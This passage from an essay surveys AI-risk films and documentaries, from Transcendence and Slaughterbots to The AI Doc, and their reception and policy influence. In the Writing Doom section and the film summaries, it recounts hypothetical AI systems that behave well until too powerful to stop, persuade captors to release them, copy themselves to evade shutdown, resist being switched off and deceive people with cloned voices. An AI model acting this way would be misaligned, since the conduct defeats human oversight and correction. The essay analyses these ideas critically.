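Wally Pfister's *Transcendence* had scientific advisers too, including two neural engineers from Berkeley. Johnny Depp plays Will Caster, an AI researcher. Anti-technology extremists shoot him, and as he is dying, his wife copies his mind into a computer and connects it to the internet. The copy makes a fortune, builds a laboratory under a desert town and uses tiny machines to heal sick people, which also lets it control them. The government and the extremists join forces, and a virus destroys the copy along with the world's computer networks. At the end, the copy seems to have meant well all along. The film did badly with critics and at the box office.

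Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film Transcendence as an occasion to write about AI risk. In an article published online just after the film's American release, and then in a British newspaper on 1 May 2014, they warned that it would be a mistake, perhaps the worst in history, to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction because they appeared in a Hollywood film. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and reply that they will leave the lights on.

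They also said that hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was studying the problem seriously. The complaint was fair, but they had a stake in it. Moss (2014) notes that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory board of one such institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tegmark had just co-founded another, the Future of Life Institute.

The article discusses *Transcendence* only in its opening, which worked well enough as publicity. The newspaper version, The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, put only the most famous name in its headline, and other outlets followed. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* presented Apple's assistant as the threat, though the article mentions it only in passing. In Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*, the writer summarised the argument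 accurately, admitted not having seen the film, and quoted a critic who found it technophobic. The scientists gained readers but also tied their warning to a film that few people took seriously.

### *Slaughterbots* (2017)

Russell's next attempt gave him more control. He had been arguing for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Russell (2022) argues that a small drone with three grams of explosive could kill a person at close range, and that a shipping container could hold a million such drones. A few people could launch them all because nobody has to steer each one. He presented this argument to diplomats in Geneva in 2015 as a matter of national self-interest. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked it, but the Americans and British did not.

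Russell told Crowder (2017) that a very senior American defence official had once seriously assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet. Russell reasoned that if this official didn't understand what the campaigners meant, probably nobody did, and that a film might help. He wrote a one-page treatment. The production company, Space Digital, kept little of it and came up with the film's best idea, a product launch. The Future of Life Institute funded the film.

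*Slaughterbots* lasts just under eight minutes. In the first part, the head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, presents a palm-sized drone on stage as if he were launching a phone. The drone dodges his hand, flies at a mannequin and blows a hole in its skull, and the audience applauds. He explains its cameras and face recognition, and says a $25 million order would kill half a city, "the bad half". The second part is mostly news reports and scenes of panic. Drones have killed politicians in the US Capitol, and nobody knows who sent them. Drones then enter university lecture halls and hunt for students who shared certain political posts. At the end, Russell appears as himself and asks viewers to help stop this.

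A salesman boasting about a drone can give a lot of technical detail without seeming to lecture or warn viewers. The news reports need no explanation because viewers know what a breaking-news banner means. The film includes all four of Entman's functions. The problem is cheap mass killing, the cause is companies and governments that hand the decision to kill to machines, the moral judgement is obvious, and Russell presents the remedy in person.

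The software in *Slaughterbots* never rebels. It kills the people it is ordered to kill, so the film is about misuse. Some officials still responded to fears of a robot takeover. Digital Trends' *'Slaughterbots' video is a real plea from scientists to ban killer A.I* opens with India's disarmament ambassador, Amandeep Gill, telling the same round of United Nations talks that the robots were not taking over the world and that humans were still in charge, neither of which the film disputes.

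*Slaughterbots* premiered in November 2017 at the meeting in Geneva, where the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons were discussing autonomous ones. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Many of Russell's AI colleagues made the opposite mistake and thought the film's sales talk was real. The film passed two million views online within weeks, and Russell was pleased to see stills from it replacing Terminators in the press. He told the journalist Fortson that he gives no interview until the paper agrees not to print a Terminator with it, which Fortson found a little ironic from the man behind the film.

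### Scharre's criticism and the reply

The most serious critic was Paul Scharre, who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), the opening of his essay for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he granted that the film "works great" as propaganda but called it a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He rated them somewhere between questionable and "completely fanciful".

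Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute replied in the same magazine, and bitwrench's *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces long passages of their reply.

The filmmakers cited the Switchblade as evidence of mass production. Manufacturers were already making this American drone, which has a 0.6-metre wingspan, in large numbers to kill people. The filmmakers also cited a 2016 test in which three fighter jets released 103 small drones that flew as a swarm. These examples support the predicted trend more than the predicted weapon, because the Switchblade needed a radio link to an operator, the 103 drones carried no weapons, and neither type fits in a palm. The filmmakers acknowledged that they were extrapolating, on the view that an arms race would make such weapons smaller and cheaper.

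Scharre was scathing about the film's treatment of defences. He listed ways to shoot down, jam, hack or snare small drones, and said that chicken wire would stop the ones it showed. The film's makers replied that after nine months of the Blitz and 40,000 German bomber sorties, British countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective, worse than at the start, although the British had every reason to improve them. Chicken wire can protect a window but not a whole city. But the war in Ukraine suggests that Scharre had a point. Soldiers there hang nets over roads and jam drones' radio links, and both help, though drones still kill large numbers of people.

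Scharre thought that governments could keep military weapons out of terrorists' hands, but that nothing could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. The film's makers replied that mass-produced micro-drones would probably cost less than an AK-47 and need no trained fighter. They put the Islamic State's 2015 budget at two billion dollars, enough to buy millions of the drones if a black market existed. They also argued that terrorist groups cannot send thousands of tanks or soldiers as states can, so they could attack on that scale only with autonomous weapons. In their view, Scharre was using terrorists' current limits to dismiss a technology that removes those limits.

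The film's makers and critics disagree most about whether a treaty would help. If the parts are everywhere, as Scharre says, a ban looks useless. But Russell told Crowder that anyone who wants a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, and that only tens of thousands require autonomy. A treaty would therefore have to stop factories rather than hobbyists. He compared it to the treaty on chemical weapons, which nobody mass-produces even though the recipes are easy to find. Russell took Syria's use of chemical weapons as evidence that other countries respond harshly to violators, while Robert Marks, the engineer who wrote the *Mind Matters* piece, took it as evidence that treaties bind only the honourable. I think the makers have the slightly stronger argument, because Scharre's hobby drones are a different danger from the one in the film.

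Nicholas Weaver, a computer scientist, agreed with the makers about the danger and with Scharre about the treaty. In Lawfare he estimated that such a drone's computer would fit in a package the size of a sugar cube, and he thought the weapons were inevitable.

Nine years on, the film's forecast is partly right. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunting down retreating fighters in Libya, though its wording does not make clear whether a person chose the targets. DSHR's Blog (2024) judged that the war in Ukraine had not yet produced slaughterbots, but had made precision strikes ten to a hundred times cheaper, which put them within reach of individuals. In *Every War Is Now a Drone War*, Bateman and Feldstein (January 2026) asked why full autonomy had still not appeared.

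The treaty has not appeared either. The Future of Life Institute (2021) released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, with a panel discussion in which Russell and Tegmark joined a campaigner and a representative of the Red Cross. The 2021 negotiations failed. Russell concluded in 2022 that advocacy, public outreach and private talks between experts had all achieved little. The institute continued to support short films, and later gave a prize to *Writing Doom*, about superintelligence.

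### *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018)

Chris Paine's documentary brought the warning about superintelligence to a general audience with hardly any story. For 78 minutes, experts and entrepreneurs talk about self-driving cars, lost jobs, political manipulation, weapons and finally machines smarter than people. The interviewees include the futurist Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, the psychologist Michal Kosinski and Elon Musk. After the film's release in April 2018, Musk paid to make it free to stream for a weekend.

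In his best-remembered lines, Musk says that an evil human dictator would at least die one day, whereas an AI could become an immortal one. He also compares humanity to an anthill destroyed by road builders who don't hate ants. The anthill comparison sums up the loss-of-control argument, and it works because everyone has harmed insects without hating them. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar comparison in Tonje Hessen Schei's documentary *iHuman* (2019), saying that people build highways without asking the animals.

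The format's weakness is that viewers have to take the speakers' word. Paine cuts from harms that reporters had already documented to predictions that nobody could check, using the same music and equally confident speakers, so viewers cannot easily tell which is which. Musk's position was also odd. He appeared as an expert, but he had co-founded OpenAI, had left its board only weeks earlier and ran a company that was developing self-driving cars. He had also paid for some people to watch the film.

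### What the Royal Society recommended

Late in 2018 the Royal Society, working with Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, published *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter*. Its contributors criticised the emphasis on bodies and extremes, as well as a lack of variety in who makes AI stories, who the heroes are and what kinds of AI appear. They worried that exaggerated hopes and fears would distort decisions about research funding and regulation.

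Much of this is true of the films of these years. Men directed all five. Samantha and Ava have women's voices, and each wins over a lonely man. The films do better on bodies, since Samantha has none and the slaughterbots look like toys.

The Royal Society thought scientists could not control the stories told about AI and should not try. It recommended a wider range of storytellers, more places where the public and researchers could discuss AI, and openness about what experts don't know. It also suggested learning from earlier arguments over technologies such as nuclear power and genetically modified crops. *Slaughterbots* follows almost none of this advice. Russell wanted a treaty, and the film would probably not have reached two million people if it had dwelt on his uncertainty about chicken wire.

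## From biased software to a rogue network, 2020 to 2025

The Royal Society had asked for more kinds of AI story and a wider range of people to tell them. Two documentaries that premiered at Sundance in January 2020 went some way towards that. Shalini Kantayya's *Coded Bias* is about software that makes decisions about people, such as whom the police should stop, and Jeff Orlowski's *The Social Dilemma* is about software that chooses what people see on their phones. Police forces and social media companies were already using these systems, so neither director had to predict anything. In 2023 the *Mission: Impossible* series returned to the older danger, with a rogue AI that breaks into the world's networks. Filmmakers have since covered both dangers, but rarely in the same film.

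### How *Coded Bias* shows an error rate

Kantayya became interested in the subject as a fan of science fiction. She told Democracy Now! (2020) that most of what people think about AI comes from films like *Blade Runner* and *The Terminator*. Then she heard talks by several women who studied the technology, including Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, and realised that software was already helping to decide who got a job, health care or a college place.

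As a graduate student, Buolamwini was building a mirror that would lay another face over her own, but the software could not find her face. A review also titled *Coded Bias* adds that it had no trouble with her light-skinned classmates. When she put on a white plastic mask, the software detected the mask. Kantayya puts this near the start of the film. In most films about software, a faulty program looks the same as a good one, but here the viewer sees the program fail to detect a person's face and then detect a mask.

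But an error rate has to be measured across many faces. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong for up to 35 percent of darker-skinned women and for less than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men. In *Now Streaming*, Sundance's article on the film, Kendall attributes this to training data made up overwhelmingly of white men.

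The mask scene also involves a different task from the study. Finding a face in a picture, guessing its gender and matching it to a name are separate tasks, and a program can do one well and another badly. Kantayya's most upsetting scene involves matching. In London, four plainclothes officers take a 14-year-old in school uniform into a side street because a camera has matched him to someone on a police list. They search him, take his fingerprints, and after ten or fifteen minutes admit that he is someone else. A campaigner from Big Brother Watch is there to explain to him what happened. The boy gives audiences one person to sympathize with on the issue of facial recognition, as Rokia did on hunger in Slovic's experiment.

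Buolamwini told Democracy Now! that the London system had a false match rate of over 90 percent. That figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by who were misidentified. Suppose the cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom the police want. If the software spots all ten and wrongly flags one in a hundred of the others, it raises about 110 alerts, of which about 100 are mistakes. About 91 percent of the alerts are then wrong, even though the software classified 99 percent of the crowd correctly. The distinction makes no difference to the boy in the side street, but it matters a lot to anyone deciding whether a better program would solve the problem.

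Buolamwini does not think better accuracy would be enough. According to Kendall, she told the Sundance audience that how people use a system matters as much as whether it works, and that they should ask whether it ought to exist at all. A perfectly accurate system could still track everyone on the street. She wanted a moratorium, and Kantayya wanted legislation. San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had banned their own agencies from using facial recognition before the premiere, and Buolamwini had testified to Congress the previous May. The film publicised a campaign that was already succeeding, so it cannot be credited with those bans.

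Kantayya is less careful about China. A young woman there speaks warmly of the "social credit" system, and Kantayya told Democracy Now! that the system watches people, scores them and takes their friends' behaviour into account. In 2020 China had government blacklists, mainly of people who ignored court judgments, along with some city schemes and commercial ratings, but no single national score.

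The experts on screen are mostly women, many of them women of colour. When asked whether that was deliberate, Kantayya said she "couldn't find any qualified men".

### The three men who run Ben's phone

Orlowski had a harder subject in *The Social Dilemma*, because a ranking algorithm, the program that orders the posts in a social media feed, works the same way whatever the user's face looks like. Most of the film is interviews with people who had built or run social media services. The main interviewee is Tristan Harris, a former Google employee who had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and later gave a similar warning about AI on stage. Between the interviews, actors play a suburban family whose teenage son, Ben, cannot put down his phone.

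The film portrays the algorithm as three men at a control panel, all played by Vincent Kartheiser from *Mad Men*. They represent the company's goals of keeping Ben on the app, getting him to bring in other people, and selling advertisements. When Ben tries to go without his phone for a week, they use the news that his former girlfriend is seeing someone else to bring him back. Later they feed him political videos, and he drifts into extremism.

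The real program estimates how likely Ben is to react to each post, weights the reactions by their value to the company and sorts the results. Suppose a like counts as one point and a comment as five. A friend's holiday photo, with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.25. An angry political video, with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 10 percent chance of a comment, scores 0.55 and goes to the top. The program doesn't understand what a girlfriend is, or that anger is bad for Ben. Orlowski is right that a system built to hold attention will use whatever holds it, but he wrongly portrays that system as men in a control room who know exactly what they are doing to Ben.

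Few critics liked the acted scenes in *The Social Dilemma*. Seven Days, a Vermont newspaper, conceded that 94 minutes of experts in office chairs would not be much fun, but still thought the family drama was terrible. Pajiba's *The Social Dilemma Looks to Spark Important Conversations but Yikes Those Reenactments* pointed out that the director, Jeff Orlowski, could have interviewed his young actors about social media instead of making them act out a contrived story. *The Social Dilemma Is a Half Missed Opportunity*, an essay from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, argued that the interviews alone would have helped many non-experts.

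Other objections went beyond taste. The New Republic complained that the only villain is a fictional algorithm, while the people who designed and profited from the real ones appear as nervous, likeable men adjusting to the camera. Reason (2020) argued that the film treats almost everybody as a helpless puppet of the technology companies. These criticisms come from different political directions but concern the same device, the three schemers working the controls. They make both the engineers who wrote the program and the people who keep opening the app seem barely responsible, which is a more serious flaw than bad acting.

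NetFamilyNews' *Beyond The Social Dilemma to Social Solutions* calls the film a polemic that passes off the view of the critics it features as everybody's reality. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* relays a complaint by Mike Masnick of the website Techdirt that Orlowski never mentions Netflix's own recommendation algorithm, although Netflix funded the film. This omission is hard to excuse, since that algorithm will have led many viewers to the film.

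### The Entity in *Mission: Impossible*

Christopher McQuarrie's *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) opens on a Russian submarine. Its crew fire at an enemy vessel that an AI has faked, and their torpedo comes back and kills them. The AI, called the Entity, then gets into the world's banks, armies and intelligence services. Ethan Hunt, the agent played by Tom Cruise, has to stop it. In *The Final Reckoning*, which McQuarrie showed at Cannes in May 2025 before its general release, the Entity takes over the nuclear missiles of one country after another.

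Because the Entity is a network with no body, McQuarrie gives Hunt physical targets to chase. One is a two-part key to a lock inside the sunken submarine, where the Entity's original source code lies. Governments want the key so they can control the Entity, and Hunt wants it so he can destroy the Entity. Another target is Gabriel, a killer from Hunt's past who works for the Entity and can be beaten in a fight. The Entity appears as a swirl of blue light on screens and works mostly by deception. It erases Gabriel from an airport's camera feeds. In Venice it imitates the voice of Hunt's friend Benji over the radio and sends Hunt down the wrong alleys while Gabriel kills a woman Hunt loves.

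The Entity's voice imitation is the most accurate part of either film. Criminals were already cloning voices for fraud when *Dead Reckoning* opened, and the Venice scene fits Tegmark's point that a dangerous AI would not need a body. The A.V. Club's *Joe Biden apparently started taking AI seriously after watching Mission* describes the Entity's plan as a subtle takeover of world politics by manipulating digital information. That is closer to the gradual loss of control some researchers describe than anything Skynet does. Gabriel is also plausible, because an AI that needed physical help would look for a person to provide it, as Ava does in *Ex Machina*.

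The plot stops being accurate when it comes to the key. Developers of today's large models have every file and still can't read a model's goals from them, so owning the Entity's original code would not give anyone control of it. Software also isn't confined to one place, as the heroes of *Terminator 3* had found out twenty years earlier. In McQuarrie's ending, Hunt's team beats the Entity by driving it out of the world's networks and into a single storage device, then unplugging the device at exactly the right moment. A real program would copy itself to the device and remain on the networks.

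As a result, the films offer a weaker remedy. Viewers see that governments cannot be trusted with such a machine, a serious political point that the president in the second film takes seriously. But the danger ends because one man survives a deep dive and manages to hang on to a biplane, and nothing the audience could vote for would have helped.

### What Biden saw at Camp David

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023 that required, among other things, developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in the Associated Press article *Biden wants to move fast on AI safeguards* that Biden had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with him and told them that if Biden had not already been worried, he "saw plenty more to worry about"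 in the film.

Other outlets made this into a story about the film. Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" the order. The political scientist Drezner collected headlines from Deadline, People, the *Times* of London and others in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, and found that none of the articles added anything about the order to the Associated Press report. The dozen articles therefore rest on one source, as do the retellings of Reagan and *WarGames*.

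That source supports only a limited claim, because Reed's sentence assumes that Biden was already worried. In the passage that Drezner quotes, Reed also describes the president looking at fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learning that three seconds of someone's voice are enough to clone it. Biden's science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his cabinet at two more. Drezner suspects that the fakes affected Biden more than the film did, and that the film mostly affected Reed.

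Federal work on AI was also already under way when *Dead Reckoning* opened in July 2023. Axios published *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) on 4 May, the day technology executives came to the White House to discuss safeguards. By June, according to Cheddar's *Biden Will Host a Forum About Artificial Intelligence with Technology Leaders*, senior officials were meeting two or three times a week to prepare federal action, and Biden was about to meet Tristan Harris in San Francisco. At that event, as the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023) record, he listed steps he had already taken, including an order that year against bias in the government's use of AI. For comparison, he cited the harm done by social media, the subject of *The Social Dilemma*, rather than a thriller, and he did so again in July.

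Popverse also pointed out that nobody had said when Biden watched the film. It could have been in the summer, while his staff were drafting the order, or shortly before he signed it.

The anecdote is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that one aide thought it added to his concern, but very weak evidence that the film changed the order. Kaplan traced Reagan's question to a directive, whereas Reed only describes a president relaxing at the weekend. The film may have made a long, technical process feel more urgent to Biden, who was already in charge of it, but nobody has shown even that. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

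### Machines as victims, and as a joke

In Gareth Edwards's *The Creator* (2023), the people who fear AI are the danger. The American government blames AI for a nuclear explosion that destroyed Los Angeles, and it is fighting a war to exterminate the machines in Asia, where people live alongside them. Joshua, a former soldier, goes to find a new weapon and discovers it is a robot child. He is supposed to kill the child but ends up protecting it. One of the robots' leaders tells him that a human coding error caused the explosion and that the machines only want to live in peace.

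In *The Creator*, Gareth Edwards keeps the nuclear disaster of the Skynet story but blames humans for it. The problem is a war to exterminate AI, the cause is fear and a convenient lie, and the remedy is to end the war. Edwards wins the audience's sympathy by casting a small girl as an AI, so he doesn't have to argue that software can suffer. If some future AI can suffer, people will need this frame. But Edwards also assumes, as Jonze did in *Her*, that the machines are kind, and a viewer who accepts that will see the wish to keep AI under control as a sort of prejudice.

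Gore Verbinski's comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* was first shown at a festival in 2025. A ragged man, played by Sam Rockwell, walks into a Los Angeles diner with what he claims is a bomb. He says he comes from the future and recruits the customers to save the world from an AI, having already failed more than a hundred times with other combinations of customers. In flashbacks, teachers face pupils who hardly look up from their phones, and a bereaved mother gets a copy of her son that recites advertisements.

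Verbinski is unusual in joining the two dangers. The people in the diner have given most of their attention to machines before any superintelligence arrives, and the film treats the rogue AI as the last stage of that habit. This is a thin account of how loss of control would happen, but it explains why hardly anyone in the diner believes the man. The film's humor also protects Verbinski from the usual complaint about accuracy, since viewers are unlikely to mistake his plot for a forecast.

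### *Writing Doom* and the argument without a robot

Suzy Shepherd, a freelance video editor, made *Writing Doom* (2024) for a Future of Life Institute contest to explain the risks of superintelligence to the public. The institute says the contest drew more than 180 entries. The organisers had planned five prizes of $10,000, but liked her film so much that they added a grand prize of $20,000 for it.

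The whole film takes place in one room, where the writers of a political television drama hear from their executives that the villain of season six must be an artificial superintelligence. Jerry, the head writer, thinks this is silly. With him are Gail, the technology consultant; Anders, who studied international relations; and Mimi, the youngest. The newcomer, Max, is a machine-learning PhD student hired because fans loved a story he wrote about the show. When someone objects that a superintelligence would be too easy to defeat, Max says it would be impossible. They then play a game where one team invents moves for the heroes and the other replies for the machine. This setup let Shepherd have the characters raise nearly every common objection.

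| Objection in the writers' room | Reply |
|---|---|
| A machine can't want anything | A chess program has no feelings, but it still picks whatever moves make winning more likely |
| Then give it a harmless goal, such as curing cancer or making people happy | It might take every computer on Earth for the research, or keep a trillion rats on heroin |
| If it is so clever, it will know what we meant | People know why evolution gave them a taste for sex, and use contraception anyway |
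| We would notice it misbehaving and turn it off | It would behave well until it was too powerful to stop |
| Keep it underground with no internet | Einstein, locked up by Neanderthals, would eventually talk one of them into letting him out |
| Cut the power everywhere | It has copied itself, and nobody could get the whole world to switch off at once |
| How exactly would it beat us? | Nobody can predict the moves of Stockfish, the leading chess program, but anyone can predict that it will win |

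Jerry is a good stand-in because he is competent and never quite gives in. Shepherd said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that whenever she did not understand a step, she gave her doubt to one of the characters and read until she could write the answer. She had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2018 and thought she knew the subject, but when one of her characters suggested turning the machine off, she found she was not sure why that would fail.

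Shepherd received expert advice in two rounds. An AI safety researcher corrected and approved the first draft. About a week before the shoot, a second reader told her that the script was interesting but not worrying, because it left out the main point. This was the *treacherous turn*, the idea that a misaligned system would act cooperatively while it was weak. She added a speech in which a five-year-old inherits a company worth billions and has to hire an adult to run it. The candidates are all cleverer than the child and know that the child is watching. The child is more likely to choose the one who promises ice cream every night. The second reader also objected to a sentence that Shepherd had copied from the Institute's own contest page, but she kept it. She also kept the line that ChatGPT "wants to be helpful", because her characters would have stopped sounding like people if she had accepted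 every correction.

Minsky never learned Kubrick's plot, and Garland already had his main ideas when Shanahan saw the script. Shepherd's second adviser changed the film's argument. Consultation had much more effect here, probably because the film consists entirely of that argument.

The writers mention biased algorithms, lost jobs and autonomous weapons early on, but then drop them because none of them is superintelligence. A viewer who came to the film worried about the boy in London is told only that a larger danger exists.

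No expert sceptic appears either. Shepherd told the interviewer that she would have been tempted to write counterarguments she found weak, and that plenty of people were already saying everything would be fine. Max does admit that the arguments are fuzzy, a line that an adviser told Shepherd to include. But an informed opponent could have challenged the chess comparison more strongly. Stockfish beats humans because chess has a winner and a loser and its makers built it to win, whereas it is disputed whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent at all. Thorstad's point about caring for things besides one's goal never comes up. One of the writers comes close to it by accident when he hears that people ignore what evolution "intended" and protests that he does want babies. Everybody treats this as a joke, but it is a fair reply, since people have kept many of the drives that evolution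 gave them.

Shepherd seems more uneasy about her method than most directors in her position. She told the interviewer that she could have made an equally good film in which AI risk does not matter, and that this made any fiction with a message feel a little like propaganda. She had felt the effect of such fiction herself, since *Slaughterbots* had made her much more afraid of autonomous weapons than reading about them had.

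At the end, the writers cannot find a way for the heroes to win, so Jerry rings the producers, who tell him to drop the "super" and do a normal AI story. Max then suggests setting the season in the present, while there is still time, with heroes who try to stop an arms race and do the research first. The film's remedy is therefore political rather than violent. It is the only film here whose characters discuss why they could not film the danger directly.

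Shepherd says that hardly anyone watches short films and that most vanish once they go online. She would have liked to make a feature.

### Filming a race

Max's version of season six has no villain either, only companies and countries that each fear the others will get there first. Writers on AI often call this kind of trap "Moloch", after the god to whom parents sacrificed children; the blogger Scott Alexander popularized the name in a 2014 essay. Two companies might both want another six months to test a new model. If only one waits, it loses its customers to the other, so neither waits, and both release a product they consider undertested. This can happen even if everyone involved is sensible and frightened.

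The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Visualizing Moloch* (29 September 2026) features Tom Cozens, who made a short film about the AI race. The race is hard to film because it has no single villain like Nathan and no key that would stop it, and destroying one company's computers would only leave the others ahead. But the film deals with a cause that *Dead Reckoning* and *Writing Doom* only touch on, and it doesn't depend on any claim about a machine's goals. The next guest, a week later in *Delisted*, was Michael Patrick Clarkson, whose film is about people whom AI helps to erase from society, a danger much closer to those in *Coded Bias* than to the Entity.

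## The AI Doc at Sundance and in cinemas, 2026

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a 104-minute documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, also presents the race between AI companies as the main cause of the danger from AI. It premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Roher had won an Oscar for *Navalny* (2022), about the Russian opposition leader, and Tyrell had made short films with handmade animation. They wanted to explain AI, from how it works to whether it might kill everyone, to people who had hardly thought about it. "Apocaloptimist" is their word for someone who expects both great harm and great benefit from AI and refuses to be cynical about steering it.

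### How the film came about

In *The Human Beings Who Made The AI Doc*, an interview on the website of the film's distributor, Focus Features, the producer Daniel Kwan says the project began in March 2023. The week after his film *Everything Everywhere All at Once* won seven Oscars, "a couple of guys from Silicon Valley" contacted him and asked what he knew about AI. Tristan Harris, the former Google employee who appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, gave his account to Shapira in *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*. He said people inside the AI companies had phoned him to ask for help raising the alarm. Harris had met Kwan and his colleagues through the success of *The Social Dilemma*, and he told them he would love to see a film about AI.

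Harris helped start the film and is one of its most quoted interviewees. He has no financial stake in it, but his Center for Humane Technology campaigns on AI and uses the film to recruit people. Viewers should probably treat his warnings as those of a campaigner.

Kwan and his producing partner Jonathan Wang teamed up with the team from *Navalny*, whom they had met during the awards season. The film had five producers, and Wang says each had a different worry. His own was that AI would make environmental and social problems worse. Diane Becker pushed to include women and a wider range of voices, and Shane Boris feared that AI would strip people of wisdom. Ted Tremper, who had worked on *The Daily Show* and the second *Borat* film, had to fit all of this into one film. In the same interview, Kwan attributes the generic title *The AI Doc* to making decisions by committee. Neither he nor Wang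 says who paid for the film.

Roher turned the job down at first. In the question-and-answer session after the premiere, reported in Silverstein's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer* (2026), he recalled swearing at the producers and telling them he had only just finished *Navalny*. They replied that the subject was very important and that he had to do it. Even after he started, he thought he had made "a grave mistake".

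The producers had hoped to finish in about a year, the editor Daysha Broadway recalls in Imagineer Systems' *The AI Doc*, but the film took almost three. Becker told the Associated Press, in a feature SHOOTonline ran as *Oscar Winners Team In Bid To Make The Definitive AI Documentary* (2026), that the film was out of date the minute they started making it. Roher told TheWrap that making the film was like having to sew parachutes after somebody had pushed him and Tyrell out of a plane.

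### Who agreed to talk

Three weeks after the Oscars, Tremper emailed more than 80 leaders in the AI industry and got six replies. He talked to those six off the record, gained their trust and worked his way up from them to the heads of the companies. The team held preliminary interviews with roughly 140 people and filmed more than 40, which produced 3,300 pages of transcripts. The film runs 104 minutes, which leaves about two and a half minutes for each person filmed, and less after subtracting Roher's own scenes.

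eDiscovery Today's *The AI Doc* (2026) lists a broad range of participants. They include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Timnit Gebru, whose work with Joy Buolamwini informed *Coded Bias*. Three chief executives also took part: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

Roher also wanted Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but reports differ on why they are missing. Silverstein writes that both declined. Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, says that Zuckerberg declined and that Musk agreed but never showed up. ScreenAnarchy's *The AI Doc* gives the same account of Musk but says Zuckerberg never returned the call. The best evidence on Musk is Roher's own account in Toronto Life's *Sam Altman is extraordinarily good at acting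 human*, where he says the team eventually got Musk to agree, "but he ghosted us at the last minute". So Musk probably didn't refuse.

### From primer to call to action

The film opens with Roher asking experts what AI is, and several of them hesitate. They settle on the explanation that a system like ChatGPT learns patterns from an enormous amount of text by predicting the next word. Because this sounds too simple to be dangerous, they explain that prediction can require knowledge. For example, being able to do the chemistry helps in guessing the last line of a worked chemistry problem. One expert says that no human programs these systems and that they are "grown". That fairly describes the billions of numbers that determine the system's answers, which training produces, but engineers do write the training program.

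Next-word prediction uncovers patterns in text, many but not all of which are true of the universe. The cartoonist Jason Chatfield, a beginner in the subject, overstated this in *Apocaloptimism & Why We Should Probably Stop Letting Billionaires Grade Their Own Homework* (2026), where he concluded that it uncovers the underlying patterns of "the entire universe".

The second part is about fear. The safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish makes Omohundro's argument with coffee instead of chess, saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off. Connor Leahy, of the research group EleutherAI, uses a version of the ant comparison that Musk and Sutskever made in earlier documentaries. When Roher asks Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whether he fears the collapse of humanity, Yudkowsky corrects this to "abrupt extermination". Harris says that some people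 he knows who study AI risk do not expect their children to live to start high school.

*The AI Doc* explains why a machine with the wrong goal would resist correction, but not why its makers can't simply give it the right one, which a beginner will surely wonder about. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes at length about AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, wrote in *Movie Review* on the blog thezvi that he could not remember the word "alignment" appearing anywhere in the film.

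Roher panics, then asks whether there is any way to be optimistic. Mowshowitz praises him for being open about this, because viewers then know that the third part is a search for reassurance rather than truth. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, says that children born now are about to enter "a period of glorious transformation". He, Microsoft's research president Peter Lee and Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei expect AI to bring advances in medicine, climate and resource management. According to TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), some of this group argue that slowing down would be unethical, since people will die of diseases that AI could have helped cure.

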